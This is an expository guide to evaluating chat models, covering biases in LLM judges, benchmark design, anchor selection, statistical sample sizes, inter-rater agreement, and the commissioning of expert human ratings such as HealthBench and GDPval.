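Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. By their account, a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. If chance agreement were 50%, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so the lower figure probably also reflects ties, which the 85% excludes. The newest judges had barely improved on GPT-4's 85%, perhaps because people disagree about many of these answers.

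### Position bias and how to correct for it

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that neither answer was likely to be much better. They then showed each judge the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first 75% of the time.

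The judge's position bias was strongest where quality is a matter of opinion. Its verdict stayed the same after the two answers were swapped in 86% of cases on mathematics and coding, but in 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. The bias almost disappeared when one model was much worse than the other.

The standard correction for position bias is to have the model judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first in both orders, neither answer wins.

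| Result over both orders | Pairs | Winner with A first | Winner with B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins twice | 45 | A | A |
| B wins twice | 30 | B | B |
| The verdict flips | 25 | A | B |
| A's win rate | | 70% | 45% |

Counting the flips as ties gives A a win rate of (45 + 12.5) / 100, or 57.5%. An evaluator who always put A first would have reported 70%, and one who always put B first would have reported 45% and named B the better model. With 100 prompts, the 95% range for the 57.5% figure runs from about 49% to 66%, so the evaluator can't yet rule out that the models are equally good.

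A flip rate of 25% is realistic for current judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates from 24% to 53% for four judges that had to pick a winner. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chat answers containing advertisements, and swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average.

Treating these flips as ties loses little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs with a known better answer. The judges' original verdicts were right for 60–69% of the pairs that didn't flip, but for only 47–51% of those that did, which is no better than guessing. Flips also tend to occur on close pairs, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that these often matter least for getting the overall ranking right.

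Many published figures for position bias give only the net effect, which can be small even when many verdicts flip. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. In the example above, the answer shown first wins 70 times in one order and 55 times in the other, or 62.5% of 200 verdicts, so the bias is 12.5 points. If the judge had favoured the answer shown first in 13 of the 25 flipped pairs and the one shown second in the other 12, the bias would be only half a point, although a quarter of the verdicts would still have flipped.

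By this measure, the bias was below half a point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning models as almost immune, but its tests used multiple-choice questions and sets of documents. GPT-5.4's result shows that a reasoning model can still be biased as a judge. The bias can also favor the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second in 794 of the 908 cases where position affected its verdict.

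Judging each pair once, in random order, costs half as much as judging it in both orders and cancels position bias on average. It works well with many prompts, but it doesn't show which verdicts would have flipped if the order were reversed. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three examples of good judgments, its consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same and the longer prompts cost four times as much.

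### Self-preference

A model acting as judge may also favour its own answers. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to conclude that the effect was real.

Self-preference is hard to separate from ordinary disagreement between judges. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the 2024 announcement of a harder test called Arena-Hard, compares scores from two judges. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4-Turbo as judge, its own score rose from 60.4 to 71.8, and those of two smaller Claude models rose by about 15 and 17 points. Favouritism may not explain these gains, because Yi-34B, an unrelated model, gained 23.5 points. The scores were win rates against an older version of GPT-4, so a judge that rated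 that version's answers lower would have raised almost every model's score.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses a cleaner test that compares the ranks different judges give to the same answer. Suppose four outside judges rank Claude's answer 2nd, 3rd, 3rd and 4th, an average of 3, and Claude ranks it 1st. The difference of two places measures Claude's self-preference on that question. A model that writes excellent answers gets no penalty, because the outside judges will rank them highly too.

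*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges marked against a rubric, and it was stronger for answers that the judge recognised as its own. A judge from a developer with no model in the comparison is safer. When every leading developer has an entrant, the evaluator can use several judges from different developers, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes, and check whether leaving out each judge in turn changes the ranking.

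### Marking mathematics

Early model judges were poor at marking mathematics, even when they could solve the problem. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered 19 when asked directly how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. When it judged two assistants' answers to the same question, one giving 19 and the other giving 20 with a detailed but wrong solution, it copied the error into its own working and chose the wrong answer.

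Zheng and colleagues tested three sets of instructions for GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the normal instructions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem before marking reduced this to 6. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate conversation, without seeing the assistants' answers, and was then given that solution as a reference. Ten questions are too few for a precise error rate, but the improvement is large. A reference only helps if it is right, so a person or a program should check it where possible.

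The best judges have since become much better. *JudgeBench* (2024) introduced pairs of answers labelled for correctness, on which GPT-4o scored only 57% using Arena-Hard's instructions. When Norman and colleagues ran the test in 2026 with their own set-up, GPT-4o scored 67%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 96%. Cheap judges remain risky, as GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, scored 70%.

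The judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench would not have revealed this difference. All 21 had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 there, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and nearly last on JudgeBench. A team that needs correct answers should therefore choose its judge using questions with known answers.

### Harder prompts from real users

MT-Bench soon neared saturation. GPT-4 had scored almost 9 out of 10 from the start, and its 80 questions are too few to detect small differences near the top of the scale. The questions were also public, so models could have been trained on them.

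In April 2024, LMSYS tested how well MT-Bench could separate 20 leading models. It counted a pair as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of the two models' scores did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the 190 pairs, or about 43. Arena-Hard, its intended replacement, separated 87.4%, or about 166. MT-Bench's rank correlation with the public arena was still high, at 0.91, but that figure does not account for uncertainty in the individual ranks.

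Arena-Hard consists of 500 prompts chosen from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. A program grouped the queries into more than 4,000 topics. Language models then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had: a specific request, specialist knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and practical use. LMSYS kept 250 topics whose prompts averaged at least 6 points and drew two prompts from each.

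The judge compares each answer with one from a fixed model, originally a 2023 version of GPT-4. It judges each pair in both orders and can rate a win as slight or large. The 1,000 verdicts cost about $25 per model in 2024, compared with $10 for MT-Bench. The prompts strongly favour technical work, and *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 57% of this benchmark's prompts involve coding or debugging. A later version added 250 creative writing prompts. The first version also had no follow-up questions.

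WildBench is designed to be closer to what people ask for. Lin and colleagues started with a million conversations between real users and chatbots, and removed non-English, toxic, very short and near-identical requests. Three language models rated the difficulty of the rest, and the team dropped those that all three rated easy. They then sampled the remaining tasks in roughly the original mix of subjects and checked them by hand, which left 1,024. Some include up to four earlier turns of conversation.

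Two language models wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, and people reviewed the checklists. One user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of facts and some references to ancient Indian history, and the checklist for that task covers each requirement. A checklist makes the judge's reasons easier to verify than a general instruction to reward helpfulness would.

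WildBench can rate single answers or compare them with those of three reference models of different strength. A comparison earns 1 point for a large win, 0.5 for a slight win, 0 for a tie, −0.5 for a slight loss and −1 for a large loss. A model with two large wins, three slight wins, two ties, two slight losses and one large loss would average (2 + 1.5 − 1 − 1) / 10, or 0.15. Because judges tend to favour longer answers, users can count a slight win as a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

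### Choosing the comparison model

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest model available was the worst choice of anchor.

One study had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in the newer Arena-Hard, about 866,000 verdicts in all, which produced a full ranking for each judge. It then tested how closely each ranking could be reproduced using only comparisons with a single anchor model. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge and the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, the result differed from the full ranking on 5 of 231 pairs of models. With o3, the strongest model, as the anchor, it differed on 21.

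o3 is a poor anchor because it beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and when two models both lose to it, the result doesn't show which of them is better. A very weak anchor has the same problem because nearly every model beats it. A comparison of two models is informative only when they get different verdicts against the anchor, which happened 45% of the time with o3 and 61% with the best anchor, o3 Mini.

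These shares determine how many prompts an evaluator needs. Suppose one model really does better than another in 55% of the informative cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard one-sided test, an evaluator needs 617 informative cases. Getting that many takes about 1,010 prompts with o3 Mini as the anchor and about 1,370 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard has.

Changing the anchor affected agreement with the public arena's ranking at least as much as switching from the worst of the five judges to the best. But a good anchor can't make up for the judge's limits. Even DeepSeek-V3's full ranking put only about three quarters of the pairs in the same order as the arena's voters.

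For two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing the models directly, without an anchor. Three models make three pairs, so this takes no more comparisons than judging each against an outside model. If there is a natural baseline, such as the version a company already uses, it should be the anchor. To rank more models, they recommend using one from the middle of the group as the anchor. A trial with as few as ten prompts was enough to identify the least informative anchors.

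### How far to trust a single verdict

A judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers even when nothing changes. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common one, and for 28% of the questions, more than 20% did. It took about 11 repeats for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50.

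The test was hard because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs, so some of the variation was position bias. But evaluators most want help with close pairs. When the same judges scored the answers separately, the average gap was less than 0.4 points out of 10, which suggests many of the declared winners were barely better. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

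A judge's average over many prompts is much steadier than its verdict on a single answer. When LMSYS ran an entire Arena-Hard evaluation of GPT-3.5 three times, the win rates were 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank models but too inconsistent to decide whether a particular answer can be sent to a customer.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the small model LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3% of answers the same score on all three attempts, but its scores on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.03 with human ratings.

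Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that the majority verdict of 17 judges on Chatbot Arena conversations disagreed with the human voter 34% of the time. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, since one visitor's vote doesn't establish which answer is correct, but the judges may also share biases from similar training. In one case all 17 picked the answer that the voter had rejected, and their preferences were very sensitive to the order of the answers.

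Ba and colleagues combined three warning signs into a risk score: an undecided panel, a judge whose confidence doesn't fit the others' verdicts, and preferences that shift when the order of the answers or the marking instructions change. In the lower-risk half of the conversations, disagreement with the voters fell to 19.5%. A team could accept those verdicts and have people review the rest.

### Validating the judge on each task

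A judge that works well on one task may fail on another. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues built JUDGE-BENCH to test this in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024). It contains 20 datasets with a total of more than 70,000 human-rated items, from translations to medical answers. They used it to test 11 models as judges.

GPT-4o's ratings of recipes had a rank correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, but the correlation was 0.26 on one set of casual conversations. On medical safety, its judgments agreed with human judgments no better than chance (a kappa of 0.01). Many models answered the medical questions with an explanation instead of a verdict, and the researchers substituted a random verdict, so those scores partly reflect a failure to follow the format. The recipe result is encouraging for someone building a cooking assistant, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o would notice dangerous advice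 about an allergy.

Bavaresco and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge against human ratings on the particular task before using it. The models they tested are now old, but the advice doesn't depend on their scores. Newer work shows that the choice of human raters also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries rated by both experts and crowd-workers. One judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd-workers'.

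The crowd-workers agreed with one another quite well, so they were not answering at random. Their ratings depended mostly on which article was being summarized, while the experts' ratings also depended on which system wrote the summary. By contrast, Bavaresco and colleagues found that judges agreed more with non-experts in their graded datasets. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless the reader knows which people and which task it refers to.

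### A checklist for trusting a judge

1. Collect human verdicts on about 200 pairs of answers from the task in question, and record who gave them. If the judge agrees on 80%, the true figure is probably within about 6 points of that.
2. Have at least two people judge the same pairs, so that there is a human level of agreement to compare with the judge's. Report both figures with and without ties.
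3. Run every pair in both orders, count flips as ties and publish the flip rate.
4. Use a judge whose developer has no model in the comparison. If that is impossible, repeat the evaluation with a judge from another developer and see whether the ranking holds.
5. Supply checked reference answers wherever there is a right answer. Then insert errors into some correct answers and make sure that the judge notices them.
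6. Compare two or three models directly. For a longer list, use a mid-ranked anchor and report how often it separates the models.
7. Repeat a sample of the verdicts, and have a person review the unstable ones if individual decisions matter.
8. Record the judge's exact version, instructions and settings. Providers can change or withdraw a model at any time, so repeat the human check whenever the judge changes.

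## Commissioning ratings from expert human evaluators

Teams need human ratings to check a model judge, and some have people rate all the answers instead of using a judge. Either way, someone has to choose the prompts, instruct the raters and work out how far to trust their ratings. Published research is a poor guide to this work. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 recent papers in which people evaluated long generated texts. Only about half described the raters' guidelines, and none calculated in advance how many ratings it needed.

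Three older evaluations are better documented. Ouyang and colleagues published OpenAI's rating instructions for InstructGPT, its tuned version of GPT-3. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta compared its chat model with competitors. Zhang and colleagues had crowd-workers score four models for HELM Instruct. Evaluators still use the same designs, although the models are obsolete.

### Writing the prompts

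The prompts should resemble what the model's users will ask, and the model's developers should not have seen them. OpenAI used real requests from its customers, at most 200 from each. It split the requests into training and test sets by customer, because one customer's requests are often similar and a random split would have put near-copies of training prompts in the test set.

When raters judge answers to other people's requests, they have to guess what the writer wanted. The intent of 7.9% of the prompts in OpenAI's test set was unclear. A team that collects new prompts can avoid this by asking each writer to add a sentence about what a good answer would do for them.

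Meta collected more than 4,000 prompts, covering factual questions, writing, language help, recommendations and casual dialogue. About half were conversations of several turns. To avoid favouring one model, Meta had people hold some of these conversations with ChatGPT, some with Llama 2-Chat and some with a mixture of the two. The set contained no coding or reasoning prompts, so the finding that Llama 2-Chat matched ChatGPT didn't apply to those tasks.

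Ratings also depend on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Meta gave one to both Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT. When it removed ChatGPT's, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. A company choosing a model should therefore test each candidate with the system prompt it would use in the product.

For the next generation of models, Meta withheld the human-evaluation prompts from the teams that built those models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Any company that tunes its own models can take the same precaution.

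### Drafting the guidelines

OpenAI asked raters to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each in its guidelines. A helpful answer, for instance, doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful summary adds no details that are missing from the original.

When these aims conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. Raters could prefer a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless, but not on high-stakes subjects such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

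These priorities can change the result, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the guidelines the raters followed. When the same contractors produced training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. Under that rule, a rater might well prefer a confident, detailed answer with a small error, even though they would have marked it down under the evaluation guidelines.

Some criteria don't work in practice. OpenAI stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because raters had to speculate about how someone might use it. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content. The easiest way to find such problems is to run a pilot. Several people rate the same 30 or so answers, discuss where they differ, and rewrite the guidelines before the main study.

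### Recruiting and screening raters

OpenAI screened its contractors by checking how often they agreed with its researchers about which text was sensitive and how to rank answers, looking for about 75% agreement. It also graded answers they wrote to delicate prompts, looking for an average of 6 out of 7, and asked them which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise.

Screening of this kind partly selects people who think like the researchers. To check whether that mattered, OpenAI hired a second group without the screening test. This group preferred the tuned models about as often as the first, and its members agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, compared with 72.6% in the screened group. The screening may have found people who were better at spotting offensive content, but it didn't make the ratings more consistent.

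For HELM Instruct, Zhang and colleagues began with 19 crowd-workers who had done well on an earlier project and kept the 16 whose scores were within one point of the researchers' more than 85% of the time on 17 test examples. This standard is lenient on a five-point scale, since a worker who always answers 4 is counted as correct whenever the researchers' score is 3, 4 or 5. A second group, recruited through the data company Scale AI, also had to keep passing hidden test questions during the work, to catch raters who start carefully and then stop reading.

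Specialist work needs stricter checks. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, required its experts to have at least four years' experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes screening by video interview, background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants went on to contribute tasks.

Supervision may also improve ratings. In *LLMEval* (2023), on-site raters were more accurate and consistent than crowd-workers or public voters. Teams without the time to recruit can buy ratings from a data company, as Hugging Face did from Scale AI, but they should still ask how the company chose and checked its raters.

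### Choosing a response format

| Format | What the rater does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better answer or calls a tie | Detects small differences | Both answers may be bad |
| Graded preference | Also says how much better it is | Separates narrow wins from clear ones | Raters differ on what "much better" means |
| Absolute rating | Scores one answer, for example from 1 to 5 | Shows whether an answer is good enough | Scores bunch near the top |
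| Written rubric | Marks each listed requirement as met or not | Shows exactly what went wrong | Experts must write it, and it misses what they didn't foresee |

Meta's raters graded their preference on a seven-point scale, from "A is much better" through "about the same" to "B is much better". Meta reported only wins, ties and losses, so readers can't tell whether its model won narrowly or by a lot.

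HELM Instruct used absolute ratings from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Several models scored close to perfect on understandability but lower on helpfulness and conciseness, a difference that a single overall preference would have hidden.

Scores on such scales often bunch together. In *DischargeBench* (2026), one physician gave 42 of 45 simulated patient conversations the top score for clarity, while another tended to score about a point lower. The two physicians gave the same score only 40–55% of the time on clarity and clinical relevance, but were within one point 85–90% of the time. They agreed that the conversations were good but couldn't reliably rank them.

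An evaluation can combine formats. OpenAI's raters compared answers, scored each one from 1 to 7, and answered 11 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it invented facts. Most of the serious failures covered by these questions were too rare to show a significant difference between models. A team worried about a rare failure, such as a cooking assistant overlooking an allergy, should write prompts designed to provoke it.

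### Hiding the models' identities

Evaluators should hide which model wrote each answer and randomise the order, because raters may favour an answer for its source or its position. Removing names doesn't always hide the source. Patwardhan and colleagues removed them from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. To check whether raters could recognise the models, evaluators can ask them at the end to guess the source of a few answers.

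### How many comparisons are enough

The number needed depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose model A's true win rate against B is *p*, leaving out ties. For an 80% chance of detecting that this differs from 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of decisive comparisons is:

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

For a true win rate of 55%, this is (0.98 + 0.418)² / 0.0025, or about 780. (The 617 given earlier for a model judge assumed a one-sided test.)

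| True win rate | Decisive comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Ties increase the number of prompts needed. In Meta's comparison with ChatGPT, 31.5% of results were ties, and at that rate an evaluator would need about 1,140 prompts to get 780 decisive comparisons. The median study in the review by Mei and colleagues used 170 items. Even without ties, that is enough to detect a difference only if the true win rate is about 61% or more. Many published findings of "no significant difference" are therefore very weak evidence that no difference exists.

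Three people's ratings of the same prompt provide less than three times the evidence of one rating, because they are correlated. If the correlation between raters is 0.4, three ratings of each prompt are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or about 1.7 independent ones. The evaluator would then need about 470 prompts and 1,410 ratings, compared with 780 of each when one person rates each prompt. Spreading the ratings over more prompts is therefore a cheaper way to estimate an overall win rate, unless good prompts are scarce.

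Having several people rate each answer is more useful when the individual verdicts matter, such as when they will be used to test a model judge. If each person has an 82% chance of picking the generally preferred answer, a majority of three picks it 91% of the time and a majority of five 96%. Meta used three raters after finding that five made little difference.

Ratings by the same person are also correlated, so a study with thousands of ratings from a handful of people can look more precise than it is. In *StudentBench* (2026), 51 experts wrote 2,028 reviews of AI tutors. Once the analysis accounted for the same experts writing many reviews, Claude Opus 5 was no longer significantly different from GPT-5.5 at designing practice exercises.

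### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is easy to understand, but it overstates raters' reliability when they would often agree by chance. Suppose two people compare 100 pairs of answers and make the same choice on 70. If each picks the first answer half the time, they would agree on 50 by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4, which means they achieved 40% of the possible improvement over chance.

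Kappa can look low when nearly all the answers deserve the same verdict. If two raters each pass 93% of answers, they will agree on about 87% by chance, and a few disagreements will lower kappa sharply. Meta instead used Gwet's AC2, which is more stable in such cases and counts close ratings on an ordered scale as partial agreement.

| Evaluation | Prompts | Raters | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
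| InstructGPT | Requests from customers kept out of training | About 40 contractors, plus a second group | Preference, a 1–7 score and 11 yes-or-no questions | 72.6% and 77.3% of comparisons |
| Llama 2-Chat | About 4,000, half with several turns | Three per pair of answers | Seven-point preference | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 |
| HELM Instruct | Seven sets of up to 100 | Two crowd-workers per answer on each of two platforms | Scores of 1–5 on five criteria | Correlations of 0.48 to 0.72, including two model judges |

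These figures use three different measures, so they don't show which group was most consistent. Meta's lower values came from comparisons between similar models, and its higher ones from comparisons with a clear winner. Agreement can therefore be low because the answers are equally good, even if the raters are careful.

*EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes that companies have at least two practitioners grade each task and a third settle disputes. If the graders' agreement, measured by kappa, is below 0.6, the company revises the rubric and doesn't base a decision on that measure. This threshold is sensible for factual requirements, but it would rule out most comparisons of overall quality, including OpenAI's. OpenAI's agreement rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 to 0.55 if chance agreement was 50%.

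Agreement figures also have margins of error. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from chat models. Their kappa for one quality was 0.40, but the 95% range ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so their agreement could be anywhere from barely better than chance to quite good.

### Rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, grades chat models' answers in medical conversations using rubrics written by physicians. Each criterion describes something an answer should or shouldn't contain and is worth between −10 and +10 points. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began, and −8 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the drug but doesn't ask when the pain began gets 2 of a possible 15 points, or 13%.

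Once the rubrics exist, a model can do the marking. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used them to evaluate 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The median summary had 12 criteria, and GPT-4.1 checked each criterion separately, more than 41,000 in all. Paying physicians to do this would have been very expensive.

To see whether such marking is reliable, OpenAI also had physicians mark some answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Most cases had two markers, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

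The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree in 64.6% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Kappa is therefore only about 0.36, slightly below that of the raters in the earlier example who agreed on 70% of pairs.

The disagreement had little to do with unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so dropping a few outliers is unlikely to fix low agreement.

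Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. When the conversation was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. Evaluators can therefore reduce some disagreement by adding the patient's age, medication or history to the prompt, unless they are testing whether the model asks for them.

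Most of the variation remained unexplained. Some of it may come from individual physicians marking inconsistently, but Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure this because no physician marked the same case twice. Showing each rater a few repeated items would be a cheap way to find out.

Agreement between experts can also depend on which model's answers they are marking. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers. About 6% of cases fell below the study's threshold for low agreement for the three models with the highest agreement, compared with 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. A single overall agreement figure would hide that some models' scores are less certain than others.

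### Professionals comparing finished work

GDPval measures whether a model's work is as good as a professional's. It has 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast, drawn from 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are public. Professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied the human work used for comparison. Each task then went through at least three reviews.

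Other professionals in the same occupation ranked the unlabelled results after seeing the request and background files. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons with the human work. In their explanations, raters often praised Claude's layout and GPT-5's accuracy. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions. A product team could use these explanations even if the overall win rates were close.

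This method is very expensive. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the main results used nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across the 220 public tasks. That is about 2,000 hours of professional time per model, although the experts may have saved some time by ranking several results together.

Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between professionals and 66% between professionals and an automated grader. Their measure gives half credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two people choosing at random among a win, a loss and a tie would score 56%, so both figures are closer to chance than they look. The automated grader, based on GPT-5, also agreed less with the professionals when judging work by OpenAI's stronger models.

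Others have since turned to model judges to cut costs. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used GDPval tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the main judge, and found that three judges gave the same verdict in 72–77% of cases. A GDPval score may therefore come from a professional or a cheap model, so it helps to check which kind of judge was used.

GDPval's tasks also come with all the necessary context and allow only one attempt, while a professional often has to find out what the client wants and revise the result. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model produces a document more than how well it works with someone on it.

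### Leaderboards run by data companies

Some companies that supply human experts to AI developers also publish leaderboards. Scale AI promotes its SEAL leaderboards, which use private questions and vetted specialists, as a remedy for contamination and unqualified raters. Mercor's AI Productivity Index, or APEX, covers investment banking, consulting, law and medicine. The tasks in its first version would take an expert 3.5 hours on average, according to *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025).

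Experts don't necessarily judge the answers on an "expert" leaderboard. In APEX, experts write the tasks and rubrics, and a model marks the answers, as Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains. The current version has 400 tasks, with four attempts at each. In late 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranked two versions of Google's Gemini 4 first and second, with 81.1% and 80.0%. The margins of error were about 2 points, so the order of those two could easily be due to chance.

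These companies have a commercial interest in the results. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, reports that Mercor earns most of its revenue from expert data for training AI. Mercor's customers include the kinds of companies it ranks, and a test that exposes weaknesses in legal or medical work also helps Mercor market the data that might fix them. This is a reason to want outside checks, though it doesn't show that the rankings are wrong.

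A less obvious risk is that the same people may produce both the training data and the test. Mercor's contractors do both kinds of work, according to Fortune (2026). If a developer buys training data from them, its model may learn their habits and preferences and so score well even if no one leaks a question. OpenAI faced this problem with InstructGPT, and its second group of raters was a good way to test for it.

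Scale AI claims its private datasets "can't be gamed", but as with other private tests, outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. Before relying on such a leaderboard, a reader should look for a public sample of questions, the rate of agreement between experts, and a list of the ranked developers that are also customers of the company running it.

### What disagreement means for a "correct" label

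Experts can agree almost perfectly when a question has a definite answer. In *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks, they checked details such as calculated values and required fields, with a kappa of 0.996. Broader judgments are less consistent. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that narrow requirements for a particular medical case gave more repeatable rankings than several general ratings, such as how well the doctor or model addressed the patient's concerns.

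In some fields, qualified people reach different answers to the same question. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of spreadsheets that professional analysts had built to value the same company, marking one as if the other were the answer key. In the median pair, only a third of the figures were close enough to count as correct (a score of 0.33).

The analysts differed most where they had to use judgment. The interest rate on a safe investment, which they could look up, matched in 66% of pairs. The company's own discount rate, which required them to assess its risks, matched in only 13%. A model marked against one analyst's spreadsheet would lose points for many choices that another professional would defend.

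Lu and colleagues therefore used exact checks for requirements such as whether the balance sheet balances, and ranges drawn from professional practice for some of the estimates. The test still distinguished levels of skill. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The best AI agent, using Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4.

A majority vote on chat answers can hide similar differences between raters. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the items. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same "correct" label, but a model judge that disagrees with a 3–2 majority has hardly made a mistake. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that evaluators should study disagreement between experts rather than remove it as an error.

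When raters disagree, the team should keep every rating and look at why they differ. If one rater missed a wrong drug dose, a senior expert should correct the label. If the prompt was ambiguous, the team should rewrite it and collect new ratings. If informed raters simply prefer different answers, the team should report the split rather than force a single label.

### Where experts are worth the money

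Experts are most useful when a bad answer can look good to everyone else. A fluent answer about a drug interaction or a contract may contain a mistake that only a doctor or lawyer would notice. Automated tests can check whether code works, but it takes an experienced programmer to see that working code is insecure or hard to maintain. Ordinary raters' preferences are a poor substitute for this knowledge. When Llama 2-Chat and another model both answered a factual question correctly, Meta's raters sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat's style. Meta warned that Llama 2-Chat's win rate on factual questions didn't show how often either model made things up.

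Expert raters cost far more than general raters. If an expert takes an hour per comparison and charges $100, 780 comparisons cost $78,000. If a general rater takes five minutes per comparison and earns $25 an hour, the same comparisons cost about $1,600. The higher price makes sense for a medical product but not for deciding whether a travel assistant should sound cheerful.

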